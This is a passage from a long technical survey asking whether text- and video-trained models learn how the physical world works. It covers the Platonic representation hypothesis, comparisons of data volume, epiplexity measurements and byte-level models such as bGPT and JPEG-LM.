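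Colour is a harder case, because text rarely states how similar two colours look. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the distances between colour words inside language models with the distances people perceive between the colours. The two matched closely, and the match improved as the models got larger. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and added a version with images. They built a layout of colours from statistics alone, using which colours tend to occur together in small photographs. This layout was much like the one from text, and both resembled CIELAB, a standard map of perceived colour differences.

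A model can learn from words that orange is close to red and far from blue, but these relations don't specify which pixel values count as orange.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues generalize from such cases, proposing that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same events, so a sufficiently good model of either should arrive at a similar account of those events.

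A simplified mathematical version of the argument uses a quantity called pointwise mutual information. For two observations a and b that may occur close together in time, it is

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If a appears in 10 per cent of short time windows and b in 5 per cent, they would share 0.5 per cent of the windows by chance. If they actually share 2 per cent, the ratio is 4 and K is 2 bits. Huh and colleagues consider learners that must distinguish pairs of observations close together in time from random pairs. Such a learner does best if the similarity between its internal codes for a and b equals K, up to a constant. Now suppose that each event has exactly one picture and one description, and that no two events share either. Two events then occur together exactly as often as their pictures or their descriptions do, so K and the best arrangement of the codes are the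 same in both kinds of data.

The proof covers learners that compare pairs of observations, not next-token predictors, although Huh and colleagues cite work that suggests similar results for those. The proof also assumes one description per event, which is a more serious limitation. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can describe what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or whether a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". When a description leaves something out, they expect the two kinds of model to agree only to the extent that the picture and text share information.

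In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a system that learns from English text and, separately, from unlabelled photos. They think it obvious that the system couldn't work out how many dogs in a photo are jumping, since nothing connects the words to the pictures. But if the words are related to one another in the same way as the pictures are, a learner could in principle use those relationships to match words to pictures without labels. Researchers have done this on small image collections, though Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that these results don't carry over to realistic data.

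To measure the agreement, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They ran the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model, then looked up the ten nearest neighbours of each picture and of each caption. The score for item i is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

sᵢ = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / 10

The overall score is the average over all items for the best-matching pair of layers, one from each model. Identical arrangements would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.01. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a strong or weak match.

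### Video and text

In *Dynamic Reflections*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025) applied the same measure to video and found that part of the gap comes from giving the models too little data about each scene. They tested 121 vision and language models on 1,024 clips of about ten seconds each. Each clip had ten one-sentence captions of around fifteen words, written by different people. With one frame and one caption, the best image model scored about 0.21. With many frames and all ten captions, the score came close to 0.4 without further training.

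The model that agreed best with text was VideoMAEv2, which trains by filling in hidden parts of a clip. This is neither next-bit prediction nor feature prediction, and no text plays any part in it. Zhu and colleagues fitted a formula to its scores for different numbers of frames, f, and captions, c:

score = 0.41 − 0.15 / f^0.75 − 0.13 / c^1.30

By this formula, 80 frames with one caption give 0.27, and adding nine more captions gives 0.40. Further additions gain almost nothing because the formula levels off at 0.41. More frames and more captions both increase agreement between the two models, but according to this curve, no number of them would make it complete.

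Video models that aligned more closely with text also tended to do better at recognising actions, estimating depth and tracking objects. The relation was weak for tracking individual points, which depends on fine local motion. Models built to generate video aligned poorly with text.

The language models' codes captured time order especially poorly. One test paired simple sentences, such as "a red circle appears after a blue circle", with matching animations. For the language models, the nearest neighbour of this sentence was the one with the colours swapped, which describes the opposite order of events. "Blue before red" means the same as the original but came no closer to it than "red before blue". The codes reflected which words occurred much more than which event happened first. Zhu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the words of a sentence, which may blur the order, so this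 doesn't show that the models ignore order when they predict the next word. Still, a model can get a high agreement score even if its codes confuse the order of events, such as whether a cup fell before or after it broke.

### Objections to the measure

Koepke and colleagues argue that the score reflects only coarse similarity. A collection of 1,024 pictures may contain just a few cars, so any model that recognises cars at all will group them. In a collection of millions, a vision model might match a car with another in the same pose, whereas a language model matches captions that name the same make of car, whatever the pose. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. The score between vision and text held steady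 only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to one per cent of all items. Video and text followed the same pattern in a collection of 100,000 clips.

Another test used captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of photographs. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length until the captions reached between 100 and 250 words, then leveled off well below the agreement between two vision models. Language models agreed closely with one another about the finer distinctions, so the remaining differences aren't just noise. Vision models and language models each seem to arrange the details consistently, but in different ways.

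Other researchers defend part of the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić adjusted several measures of agreement to account for the scores that unrelated models would get. Agreement on the overall arrangement of items then dropped substantially, but agreement on near neighbours remained, for both video and images. Koepke and colleagues reply that comparing ten neighbours out of about a thousand items is still a coarse test.

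Researchers also disagree about whether better language models still agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off for recent models on tests of knowledge and reasoning. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suspected that the short, noisy Wikipedia captions caused this. With careful human descriptions, the correlation between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66. It fell only to 0.59 when they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. The agreement itself rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But this study also used samples of 1,024 items, so its result doesn't resolve the objection about fine detail.

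On balance, models trained on text and models trained on images form similar broad categories, but there is little evidence that they agree in detail. Even perfect agreement would not show that either model can predict how objects behave, because the measure only compares which things the models treat as alike. For example, two models could both group pendulums with swings even if neither could predict a pendulum's period.

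### Visual abilities from language training

Language training is also useful preparation for vision. Huh and colleagues describe earlier work in which a single linear map from a vision model into a language model was enough for good results at captioning pictures and answering questions about them. They also cite a study in which Sharma and colleagues asked models trained only on text to write programs that draw images. A vision network trained only on those drawings learned decent visual features.

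*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), by Junlin Han and colleagues, examines which kinds of text produce such abilities. The team trained language models on different mixtures of text, then attached a vision encoder and tested them on questions about images. Code, mathematics and academic writing helped most with questions that required reasoning about the image. Text describing how things look was also necessary, but a modest amount provided most of the benefit. The ability to perceive details seemed to come from varied text, and it depended more than reasoning did on the vision encoder and the later training on images.

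These results are consistent with text supplying general ways of reasoning about objects and visual data supplying the details. They don't show that the language model knew how things look before it had an encoder. A person who reasons well about shapes will also learn faster from their first pictures, even without knowing beforehand how things look.

### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

Psychology provides the clearest measurements of what text-only models lack. In *Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Xu and colleagues asked language models to rate 4,442 words on the same scales people had used. For one set of human ratings, 829 people rated properties such as how pleasant or concrete a word is. For the other, about 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a concept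 through each sense and how much they use body parts such as the hands or legs when they act on it.

The models' ratings were closest to the human ratings on non-sensory properties, further away on sensory ones, and furthest on bodily movement. Models also trained on images were closer to the human ratings on properties related to vision. This would be expected if text leaves out part of sensory experience and images restore some of it, but these models also differed from the others in many other ways. The ratings also concern human experience more than physics. A model could misjudge how much people use their legs to deal with a ladder and still predict exactly when the ladder will slip.

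*LLMs are stuck in Plato's cave* notes that most modern language models also accept images, which makes their success on physical puzzles hard to credit to text. If such a model correctly predicts which stack of blocks will topple, it may have learned this from physics textbooks, photographs or both. Separating these sources requires comparing models that differ only in their visual data.

### Facts left out and facts hard to describe

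Some physical facts are rare in text only because everybody knows them. Bender and Koller mention four-legged dogs as a case where how often people write about something may not match how common it is. Almost every dog has four legs, but people seldom mention the number unless a dog has three. A model that relied only on how often phrases occur could get the wrong impression, but a single sentence in an encyclopaedia is enough to correct it. Gaps like this shrink as the amount of text grows, or when somebody writes the obvious facts down.

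Other facts are hard to put into words, such as the way a shoelace moves while someone ties it. Instructions can name the loops and give the order of the steps, but they don't give the shape of the lace at each moment, or how it bends, slides and tightens under a particular pull. Another page of instructions would add little of this. Text could contain all of it, since someone could write out the pixel values, as Koepke and colleagues note. But that would be raw video written as digits, and people don't write such text, so a text-only model can't learn from it.

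## How much of video a limited learner can use

Yann LeCun argues for learning from video on the grounds that cameras and eyes take in so much data. At a conference in Paris in 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimated that all the text on the internet comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. He said a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes alone.

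### Counting bytes

Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, gives an older version of LeCun's argument, with the arithmetic. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun counted a million optic nerve fibres per eye and assumed that each one carries ten bytes a second:

16,000 h × 3,600 s/h × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes/s ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

For the text, he multiplied 10¹³ tokens by 0.75 words per token and two bytes to get about 1.5 × 10¹³ bytes. He concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models (his figures give a ratio of 77). The newer version no longer shows the child ahead. Its estimate for text is about seven times larger, and its estimate for vision is what the same formula gives at one byte per second per fibre.

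The total also depends on where in the visual system one counts. The forum post *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* starts from 130 million light-sensitive cells firing ten times a second, which gives 162.5 megabytes a second. At that rate, the child would receive more than 9 × 10¹⁵ bytes during its waking hours, over 90 times LeCun's new figure.

If we count words instead, a language model gets more data than a child. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most roughly a million words a month, or 60 million by age five. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 500 billion tokens, over 8,000 times as many.

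A comment on the forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people. They take in few or none of the visual bytes, yet they learn that cups fall and that walls are solid, partly through touch. The comment adds that the leading AI models have also trained on images, so a fair count would include those bytes in the models' total.

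How much data a learner needs depends on what it has to learn. Scientific American describes a model that learned to match words to images from 61 hours of footage and sound from a baby's head camera. That is less than half a per cent of LeCun's 16,000 hours, but the model didn't have to predict the next bit of the footage.

LeCun accepts that video is more redundant than text but considers this an advantage, because self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting some parts of the data from others, works only if the parts are related. He is right about that, but redundancy is not enough. A film of a blank wall is almost completely redundant, and a model would learn everything in it within a few frames. Yet it can have the same byte count as a film that takes a long time to learn and teaches the model something useful.

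### Sensor noise and a moving ball

Suppose a camera takes greyscale pictures of a million pixels each, the only moving thing in them is a ball, and random sensor noise typically shifts each pixel's brightness by about one level out of 256. Noise of that size has an entropy of about 2 bits, so even the best possible predictor has an average loss of about 2 bits per pixel, or 2 million bits per frame. Real cameras vary, and ordinary video compression removes much of the noise.

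Four numbers describe the ball's motion in the picture, two for position and two for velocity. At 10 bits each, enough to distinguish 1,024 values, they come to 40 bits.

Now take a model that knows what the ball looks like but not how it moves. It can spread its probability evenly over all 2⁴⁰ combinations of position and velocity. As with the mixture of programs two sections ago, this costs it at most minus the logarithm of the weight on the right combination, which is 40 bits. Perfect knowledge of the ball's motion can therefore save no more than

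40 / 2,000,040 ≈ 0.002 per cent

of the loss. A longer clip doesn't help. Over ten seconds at 25 frames a second, the saving is at most 10,000 bits out of 500 million, which is the same proportion. In text, by contrast, a good language model needs very roughly one bit per character. A page of 3,000 characters then costs about 3,000 bits, and a fact worth 40 bits makes up more than 1 per cent of them.

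A model can still learn a pattern that accounts for only a small share of the loss. Training can't reduce the noise, but the random adjustments that noise causes largely cancel out over many frames. However, the model could also learn other patterns that reduce the loss far more. If predicting flickering light slightly better saves 0.01 bits per pixel, it saves 10,000 bits per frame, 250 times as many as predicting the ball. A model with limited size and training time will tend to learn the patterns that save the most bits first. Its loss can then be within a few thousandths of a per cent of the minimum even if it has learned nothing about how balls move. LeCun concludes from the amount of unpredictable detail in video that models shouldn't predict pixels at all.

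### Structural information and time-bounded entropy

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure the regularities in data separately from the noise, for a learner with limited compute. They imagine sending a data set X as a two-part message. One part is a program P that gives a probability to every possible data set. The other is the data itself, encoded with those probabilities, and its length is the log loss. Only programs that finish within a time limit T are allowed. The best program, P*, is the one with the shortest expected message:

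P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over the data sets that the source could produce. The two parts of the shortest message give two quantities:

structural information, or epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[ log₂ 1/P*(X) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three programs are fast enough and the data set has a million bits. A program of 100 bits treats the data as random, so the encoded data still takes 1,000,000 bits. One of 5,000 bits reduces it to 900,000, and one of 50,000 bits reduces it to 870,000. The totals for program plus encoded data are 1,000,100, 905,000 and 920,000 bits. The 5,000-bit program gives the smallest total, so the structural information is 5,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 900,000. With ten times as much data from the same source, the 50,000-bit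 program gives the smallest total, 8,750,000 bits compared with 9,005,000 for the 5,000-bit program. Its extra length now saves more bits than it adds, which is why structural information typically grows with the size of the data set.

Coin flips have high entropy and almost no structure, and the sequence 010101… has very little of either. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator counts as random here, even though a short, fast program produces it, because no feasible predictor can do better than chance without the secret starting number. The same output has low Kolmogorov complexity, which puts no limit on running time.

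Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information training puts into them. Counting the bits of the stored weights would overstate it, especially for a large network that has seen little data. They use the loss curve instead. At each step i, the current model Pᵢ first predicts a new piece of data Zᵢ and then learns from it. If P_M is the final model, the estimate is

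|P| ≈ Σᵢ [ log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ) ]

The estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Noise adds the same amount to the loss of the early models and the final one, so it cancels out. The estimate is zero if the loss never falls, small if it drops at once and then stays flat, and large only if it declines substantially over a long period. For example, a model whose loss averages 0.1 bits per token above its final value over a billion tokens has absorbed about 100 million bits.

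Finzi and colleagues repeat this for different model sizes and amounts of training, then choose the combination that gives the shortest message within the compute limit. They admit that the area is a rough estimate, because it doesn't prove that a program of that length exists and runs fast enough. Their more rigorous method trains a "student" model on data that a "teacher" model generates, and adds up how many more bits it takes to encode the data at each step with the student's predictions than with the teacher's. This method typically takes two to ten times as long and gives figures several times smaller, but it mostly ranks data sets in the same order.

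### Simple rules that take long programs to predict

An ideal predictor with enough footage would move towards a short set of general laws. A limited learner may need a much longer program, as Finzi and colleagues show with cellular automata. Each of their automata is a row of cells with values of 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from the old values of the cell and its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one.

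The team trained transformers to read a row of 64 cells and predict its state 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which makes regular patterns, the models learned quickly and picked up little structure. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the result from randomness. Rule 54 produces small patterns called gliders that travel along the row and collide. Under this rule, the loss kept falling slowly and the structural information was high.

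In another experiment with rule 54, the models had to predict 64 steps ahead. Some predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows, four steps apart. With little compute, the direct models did better, and they learned more structure as compute increased. Finzi and colleagues think these models learned how more and more kinds of gliders move and interact, although they infer this from the code lengths without probing the networks. Beyond a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step models suddenly gave the shorter message, and the structural information dropped sharply. These models had probably learned the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly.

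Water also follows short equations, but no learner can track every molecule in a splash. A model would have to learn about waves and drops to predict a splash with limited computation, just as the direct models apparently learned about gliders. Finzi and colleagues accept that a much simpler program might reproduce natural data by simulating the basic laws of physics, but they expect it to need more computation than any physical observer could perform. A limited model could therefore predict video well without containing the laws a physicist would write down. The comparison is weaker for a single ball, because successive frames show all the intermediate positions. The model only has to predict one short step at a time, and applying the rule for that step takes little computation.

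A model can't predict some details however much it learns about waves. Finzi and colleagues trained a model on the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, in which tiny differences between starting points grow into large ones. Knowing the starting point hardly improved the model's loss when it had to predict the state far enough ahead. But the model learned roughly how often the system visits each region of its path. A video model could similarly learn how waterfalls generally move, even though it can't predict where a particular drop will be a minute later.

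A predictor also has to work out things the picture doesn't show. Graphics software starts with a ball's size and distance and draws the image, whereas a model that predicts the image has to reason backwards from pixels to size and distance. To study this kind of inference, the team hid up to five of 32 starting cells and asked models to predict the row after four steps of rule 30. The loss reached the theoretical minimum, one bit per hidden cell, but the compute required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the models tried every possibility. Structural information also increased, because the models had to learn to infer hidden causes, something the program that made the data never does.

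### Text, chess, images and video

Finzi and colleagues then compared natural data sets, using models of up to 160 million parameters and at most 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Each data set had five billion tokens, according to the main text and appendix, though one caption gives one billion. In web text and records of online chess games, a token was one character. In CIFAR-5M, a collection of small pictures, it was one pixel of a 32-by-32 greyscale image, so five billion tokens are about 4.9 million images. The models therefore predicted the next byte or pixel of raw data.

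Text had the most structural information, followed by chess and then images, but structure was a tiny part of the total in all three. In the images, over 99 per cent of the information was random, mostly the exact values of individual pixels. Since a character and a greyscale pixel each fit in one byte, text contained more learnable structure per byte than images. This is a direct objection to comparing a child's data with a language model's in bytes.

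For larger amounts of data, the team used scaling laws, formulas that other researchers had fitted to the losses of models of different sizes. They considered a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ FLOP, about what Meta used to train Llama 3 70B. Language again came first and images last. The ranking is easy to reproduce from their constants. In the limit of unlimited compute, the estimate for D tokens is

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

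where the constants β and D₀ describe how the loss falls as training data increases. For a trillion tokens, their constants give these values, in billions of bits:

| Data | Structural information | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 2,700 |
| Images, as 16 × 16 learned codes | 14 | 6,100 |
| Video, as 16 × 16 × 16 learned codes | 7.5 | 1,700 |
| Images, as 32 × 32 raw pixels | 5 | 3,300 |
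| Images, as 16 × 16 raw pixels | 3 | 3,900 |

At 10²⁵ FLOP, the figures for structure are slightly lower but in the same order. Replacing pixels with learned codes raises the figure for images considerably. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the codes let a model concentrate on larger structures. Video has less structure and less entropy per token than images of the same resolution, presumably because each frame largely repeats the one before.

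The video estimate is for next-token prediction on codes from a learned encoder. The table has no row for raw video because the team had no scaling law for it. If video follows the same pattern as images, raw video would have less structure per token than the codes, but that is a guess.

### From structure to physics

Epiplexity counts all learnable structure, whatever it is about, so these results do not show that text teaches more physics than video. Much of the structure in text concerns spelling, grammar and how people talk. Nobody has measured what share of the structure in text or video is about how objects move, but if it were 1 per cent in text and 20 per cent in video, video would supply 1.5 billion bits of such structure and text 0.9 billion.

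Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a higher value doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task, and one of their chess experiments illustrates this. They wrote out the same games in two ways, with the moves either before or after the final board. Predicting the moves from the final board is harder, and the models trained this way had a higher loss but learned more structural information. After further training on new tasks, these models were clearly better at judging which player was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

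The large estimates also rest on old measurements. The scaling laws for images and video date from 2020 and the one for language from 2022. The older laws are based on a different way of counting model parameters, so Finzi and colleagues had to convert them before making the comparison. They were also measured on tiny images, and later encoders may turn video into codes that are much easier or harder to learn from. Moderate errors wouldn't eliminate the gap between text and video, but the exact ratio of twelve isn't reliable.

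More video could make up for less structure per token, but the formula suggests that a model would need far more of it. For video β is 0.718, so ten times as many tokens give only 1.9 times as much structure. For text β is 0.285, and ten times as many tokens give 5.2 times as much. To match the structure in a trillion text tokens, a model would need about 7,000 trillion video tokens. At 256 codes per frame and 25 frames a second, a trillion video tokens is about five years of continuous footage, so 7,000 trillion is well over 30,000 years. The largest video sites may well hold that much, but training a model of a given size on it would take about 7,000 times the compute. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data behind the scaling laws, and a small change in β changes it a lot. If β were 0.6 and the structure in a trillion video tokens stayed the same, 500 times as much video would be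 enough.

### Learning from the results of human thought

Sergey Levine, who studies robot learning at the University of California, Berkeley, notes in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025) that video prediction models have not achieved as much as next-token prediction has with language. One might expect them to learn about the physical world through experience, as people do. He thinks language models have succeeded because text records the results of human thinking, which lets them copy parts of people's mental representations without having to discover how to form them from experience. Levine compares this to scanning human brains very indirectly.

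The forum post *The cave allegory revisited* uses a similar image, in which GPT is a blind oracle in a deeper cave that only hears the prisoners talk about the shadows. If the Platonic representation hypothesis from the last section is right, a good enough video model should learn much the same representations as a language model. Levine argues that text has an advantage over ordinary footage because people have already selected and interpreted what they write about.

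Finzi and colleagues' theory helps explain this advantage. Processing data can add meaningful information to it for a learner with limited computing power, but not for one with unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, but AlphaZero's networks have tens of millions of parameters, and the structure in them came from a huge amount of computation. People also do a lot of processing between seeing something and writing about it. A witness who writes the 36-character sentence "The glass slipped because it was wet" has found the relevant object among millions of noisy pixels and named a cause.

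The measurements fit Levine's explanation, but they also fit another. Text and chess games, which had the most structure in the smaller comparison, both record human decisions. But they also consist of symbols without sensor noise, which alone could explain much of their lead over images. Rule 54 produced plenty of learnable structure with no human thought in the data, and Othello-GPT learned to track the board from random games, which contain no player's reasoning. Prediction can therefore uncover hidden structure in data that contains no human reasoning, at least when the data is clean and symbolic.

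Under Levine's explanation, video could also teach a model regularities that people haven't put into words, but the model would have to find them in the pixels itself.

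## Predicting bytes and pixels directly

A model has to read a great many pixels to find regularities in even a short video clip. A colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in computer vision, takes up 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 bytes. At 24 frames a second, one second of uncompressed video comes to about 3.6 million bytes, or 29 million bits, which is as much data as about 1,200 pages of English prose. The models closest to next-bit prediction therefore predict whole bytes or pixels, and most work on still images no bigger than an icon.

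### The cost of long sequences

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, connect distant parts of a sequence through attention. At each position, the network computes a score for every earlier position and takes in more information from those with high scores. A sequence of n tokens requires about n²/2 scores in each layer. For 1,000 tokens, that is half a million scores, but the bytes of one second of video require about 6.5 trillion, and ten seconds require a hundred times as many.

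Generating a picture is also slow, because the model must finish each pixel before starting the next. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Models in Vision*, estimate that the computation needed to generate an N-by-N image pixel by pixel grows as N⁶, so doubling the width and height multiplies it by 64. They assume that the network recomputes everything for each new pixel. If it stores its earlier results, as language models normally do, the computation for attention grows as N⁴, and the same doubling multiplies it by 16.

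The first researchers to predict pixels directly worked with small images. PixelRNN (2016) read an image row by row and predicted each pixel with a recurrent network, which carries a summary of what it has read from one step to the next. PixelCNN instead used filters over nearby earlier pixels. Xiong and colleagues report that models in this family produced remarkably good images at 32 by 32 pixels, and also mention attempts from 2017 and 2019 to generate video pixel by pixel.

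In 2020, OpenAI's iGPT applied the architecture of the language model GPT-2 to pixels. Han, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jpeg-LM* that iGPT sorts all colours into 512 groups and uses one token per pixel, so a 32-by-32 image takes 1,024 tokens. A 256-by-256 image would take about 65,000 tokens, or 196,000 without the grouping.

### Reading bytes in patches

Another way to save computation is to let the expensive part of the network read several bytes at once. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Language Models*, did this in bGPT, a model with 110 million parameters whose two-level design follows earlier byte models such as MegaByte. It works in four steps:

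- it cuts a file into patches of 16 bytes;
- it turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers;
- a network of 12 layers reads the patches so far and predicts a similar list for the next patch;
- a smaller network of 3 layers uses this list to predict the 16 bytes of the patch one at a time, each given the earlier bytes in the patch.

The model still predicts one byte at a time, and training minimises the ordinary log loss. But the large network only compares patches with patches, and the small one only compares bytes within a patch. For a file of 8,192 bytes, the longest that bGPT can process, one layer from each network together compute about 200,000 attention scores, compared with 34 million for a single layer that compares all the bytes. The large network also runs only once for every 16 bytes.

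Patches of 16 bytes would reduce the 6.5 trillion scores for one second of video to about 25 billion, still 50,000 times as many as for a text of 1,000 tokens. bGPT's maximum input is 8,192 bytes, about a twentieth of one 224-by-224 frame.

Wu and colleagues trained versions of bGPT on Wikipedia, uncompressed 32-by-32 pictures and one-second recordings of speech, then trained them further to classify items from smaller data sets. The best versions came close to specialised models on news articles (92.5 per cent correct, against 94.5) and spoken commands (96.0 against 98.1). The gap was larger on pictures (88.7 against 98.1). Wu and colleagues suspect that reading a picture as one long line makes it hard for the model to use its two-dimensional structure. In a colour picture 32 pixels wide, each pixel is 96 bytes, or six patches, away from the one directly below it.

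### A simulated processor

bGPT did best on data without noise. In one task, it read a tune in ABC notation, which writes music as letters, and predicted the bytes of the matching MIDI file, which tells an electronic instrument what to play. After training on about 100,000 tunes, its loss was 0.0011 bits per byte. The MIDI files in this collection average 1,916 bytes, so once the model had read a tune, it needed only about two bits to specify the whole file. After training on only 1,000 tunes, its loss was 0.24 bits per byte.

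In the other task, bGPT simulated a simplified computer processor. Each example listed up to 256 random instructions, followed by the contents of the processor's registers (its small internal memory) after each step. The model had to predict these contents. It got 27 per cent of the bytes right after training on 10,000 examples, 99.97 per cent after 100,000 and over 99.99 per cent after a million. There are far too many possible programs for it to have memorised the answers.

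Wu and colleagues call such models simulators of the digital world, which is a fair description for this processor. But the files contain every instruction and register exactly, and these determine the next state. A clip of a falling cup doesn't record the cup's mass or velocity, and the picture also depends on the lighting, the camera and sensor noise. The processor task is therefore closer to Othello or a cellular automaton than to learning physics from video. bGPT also learned only what the processor's instructions do, and nothing about the currents and heat in a real chip.

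### Patterns shared by text, sound and pictures

Compression experiments test whether learning from one kind of data helps with another. Delétang and colleagues combined a language model trained on text with arithmetic coding to compress images and audio. *Large Language Model for Lossless Image Compression with Visual Prompts* (2025) reports that the method beat PNG, a standard lossless format, on greyscale images.

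The model had learned from text, so it probably picked up the image's patterns from the part it had already read. Even a simple pattern can save a lot of space. If each pixel differs from its left neighbour by at most eight brightness levels in either direction, there are only 17 possible values, and each pixel takes about 4.1 bits instead of 8. A predictor can therefore nearly halve the file without any information about what the image shows.

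Later compressors trained on images as well. *FLM* (2026) describes one that used iGPT and compressed images better, from which its developers concluded that better understanding leads to better compression. *Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression* (2024) trains a language model further on next-pixel prediction and beats both standard and learned compressors. However, decompression is much slower because the model has to recover the pixels one at a time.

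Wu and colleagues provide a more direct test of transfer. They first trained bGPT on one kind of data, then continued its training on another and measured the loss. For comparison, one version skipped the first stage. These are the losses in bits per byte, so lower is better:

| First trained on | News text | Pictures | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.35 | 3.49 | 1.54 |
| Text | 1.06 | 3.67 | 1.57 |
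| Pictures | 1.42 | 3.12 | 1.53 |
| Speech | 1.40 | 3.33 | 1.48 |

Training on speech helped with pictures, and training on pictures helped slightly with speech. But text made the model worse at predicting both, and both made it worse at predicting text. One likely reason is that pictures and sound recordings consist of measurements that tend to change smoothly, so a byte of 127 often comes next to one of 128. The byte values of letters have no such relation to what the letters mean. (Text did slightly improve the model's accuracy at sorting pictures and speech into categories.)

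This doesn't contradict the result of Delétang and colleagues. They compared a text-trained model with PNG, whereas Wu and colleagues compared one with a model trained only on pictures. A text-trained model can compress pictures better than PNG even if text training is a worse starting point for learning from pictures than no prior training.

Neither experiment shows that the models transfer knowledge of physical objects from one kind of data to another. Speech recordings contain little information about what cats or lorries look like, so the gain on pictures more likely came from general patterns in smooth signals. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis that text and images lead to the same model of reality concerns much more abstract patterns, which a small byte model may never learn.

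Large commercial models can now write out pictures pixel by pixel as text. In *PixelBench*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to choose up to eight colours and fill a grid with the colours' numbers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew named objects on a 64-by-64 grid, and an image-recognition model picked the right name out of 500 for 94 per cent of them. Recognising an object from a written grid was harder. With ten names to choose from, Astra was right 67.5 per cent of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12.5 per cent, barely above chance. Most of the seven models also accept images, so these scores don't show what a text-only model could do. None of the scores came from next-pixel prediction.

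### Compressed and uncompressed files

In an uncompressed video, related pixels are always the same distance apart in the file. For 224-by-224 colour frames, a pixel's right-hand neighbour starts 3 bytes after it, the pixel below it 672 bytes after, and the same pixel in the next frame 150,528 bytes after. A model can learn these distances once and then use them to compare pixels anywhere in the video.

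Compression removes this regular arrangement. *Compressed-Language Models for Understanding Compressed File Formats* (Pérez, Pardo et al., 2024) describes how JPEG, the usual format for photographs, stores a picture. JPEG separates brightness from colour and usually stores the colour at lower resolution. Then it cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of fixed wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It rounds the amount of each pattern, which reduces many of the fine patterns' amounts to zero, and replaces runs of equal values with a count. Finally, it gives frequent values short codes and rare values longer ones.

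These codes make the file fragile. Suppose A has the code 0, B has 10 and C has 11. The sequence BBBB is then 10101010. If the first bit changes, the file reads 00101010, which decodes to AABBB. There are now five values instead of four, so every later value shifts by one place. The codes also ignore the boundaries between bytes, so the same byte can stand for different things depending on where the last code ended.

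A perfect compressor would leave a next-bit predictor nothing to learn, because if any bit were still predictable, a better compressor could make the file smaller. JPEG is far from perfect. It mainly removes repetition within small blocks and detail that people hardly notice, so a model can still learn how blocks form faces or trees.

Pérez and colleagues tested whether a small transformer could learn from such files one byte at a time. They used JPEGs of 32 by 32 pixels, showing either handwritten digits or photographs in ten categories. The model recognised 97 per cent of the digits but only 57 per cent of the photographs, though further training raised the figure for photographs to over 74 per cent. The team also made every possible single-byte change to ten files of each kind. The model's first guess at the changed byte was right 84 per cent of the time for digits and 80 per cent for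 photographs. The model also generated 180 new files, all but four of them valid JPEGs. A model can therefore learn the format despite its fragile codes, at least for tiny pictures.

### JPEG-LM and AVC-LM

Han and colleagues used the same idea for larger images. Their JPEG-LM has seven billion parameters and uses the Llama 2 architecture, with no parts designed for vision. They trained it from scratch on 23 million compressed images of 256 by 256 pixels. Its tokens are bytes or groups of bytes that often occur together. Each image takes about 5,000 tokens, roughly a fortieth of the 196,608 bytes in its raw pixels.

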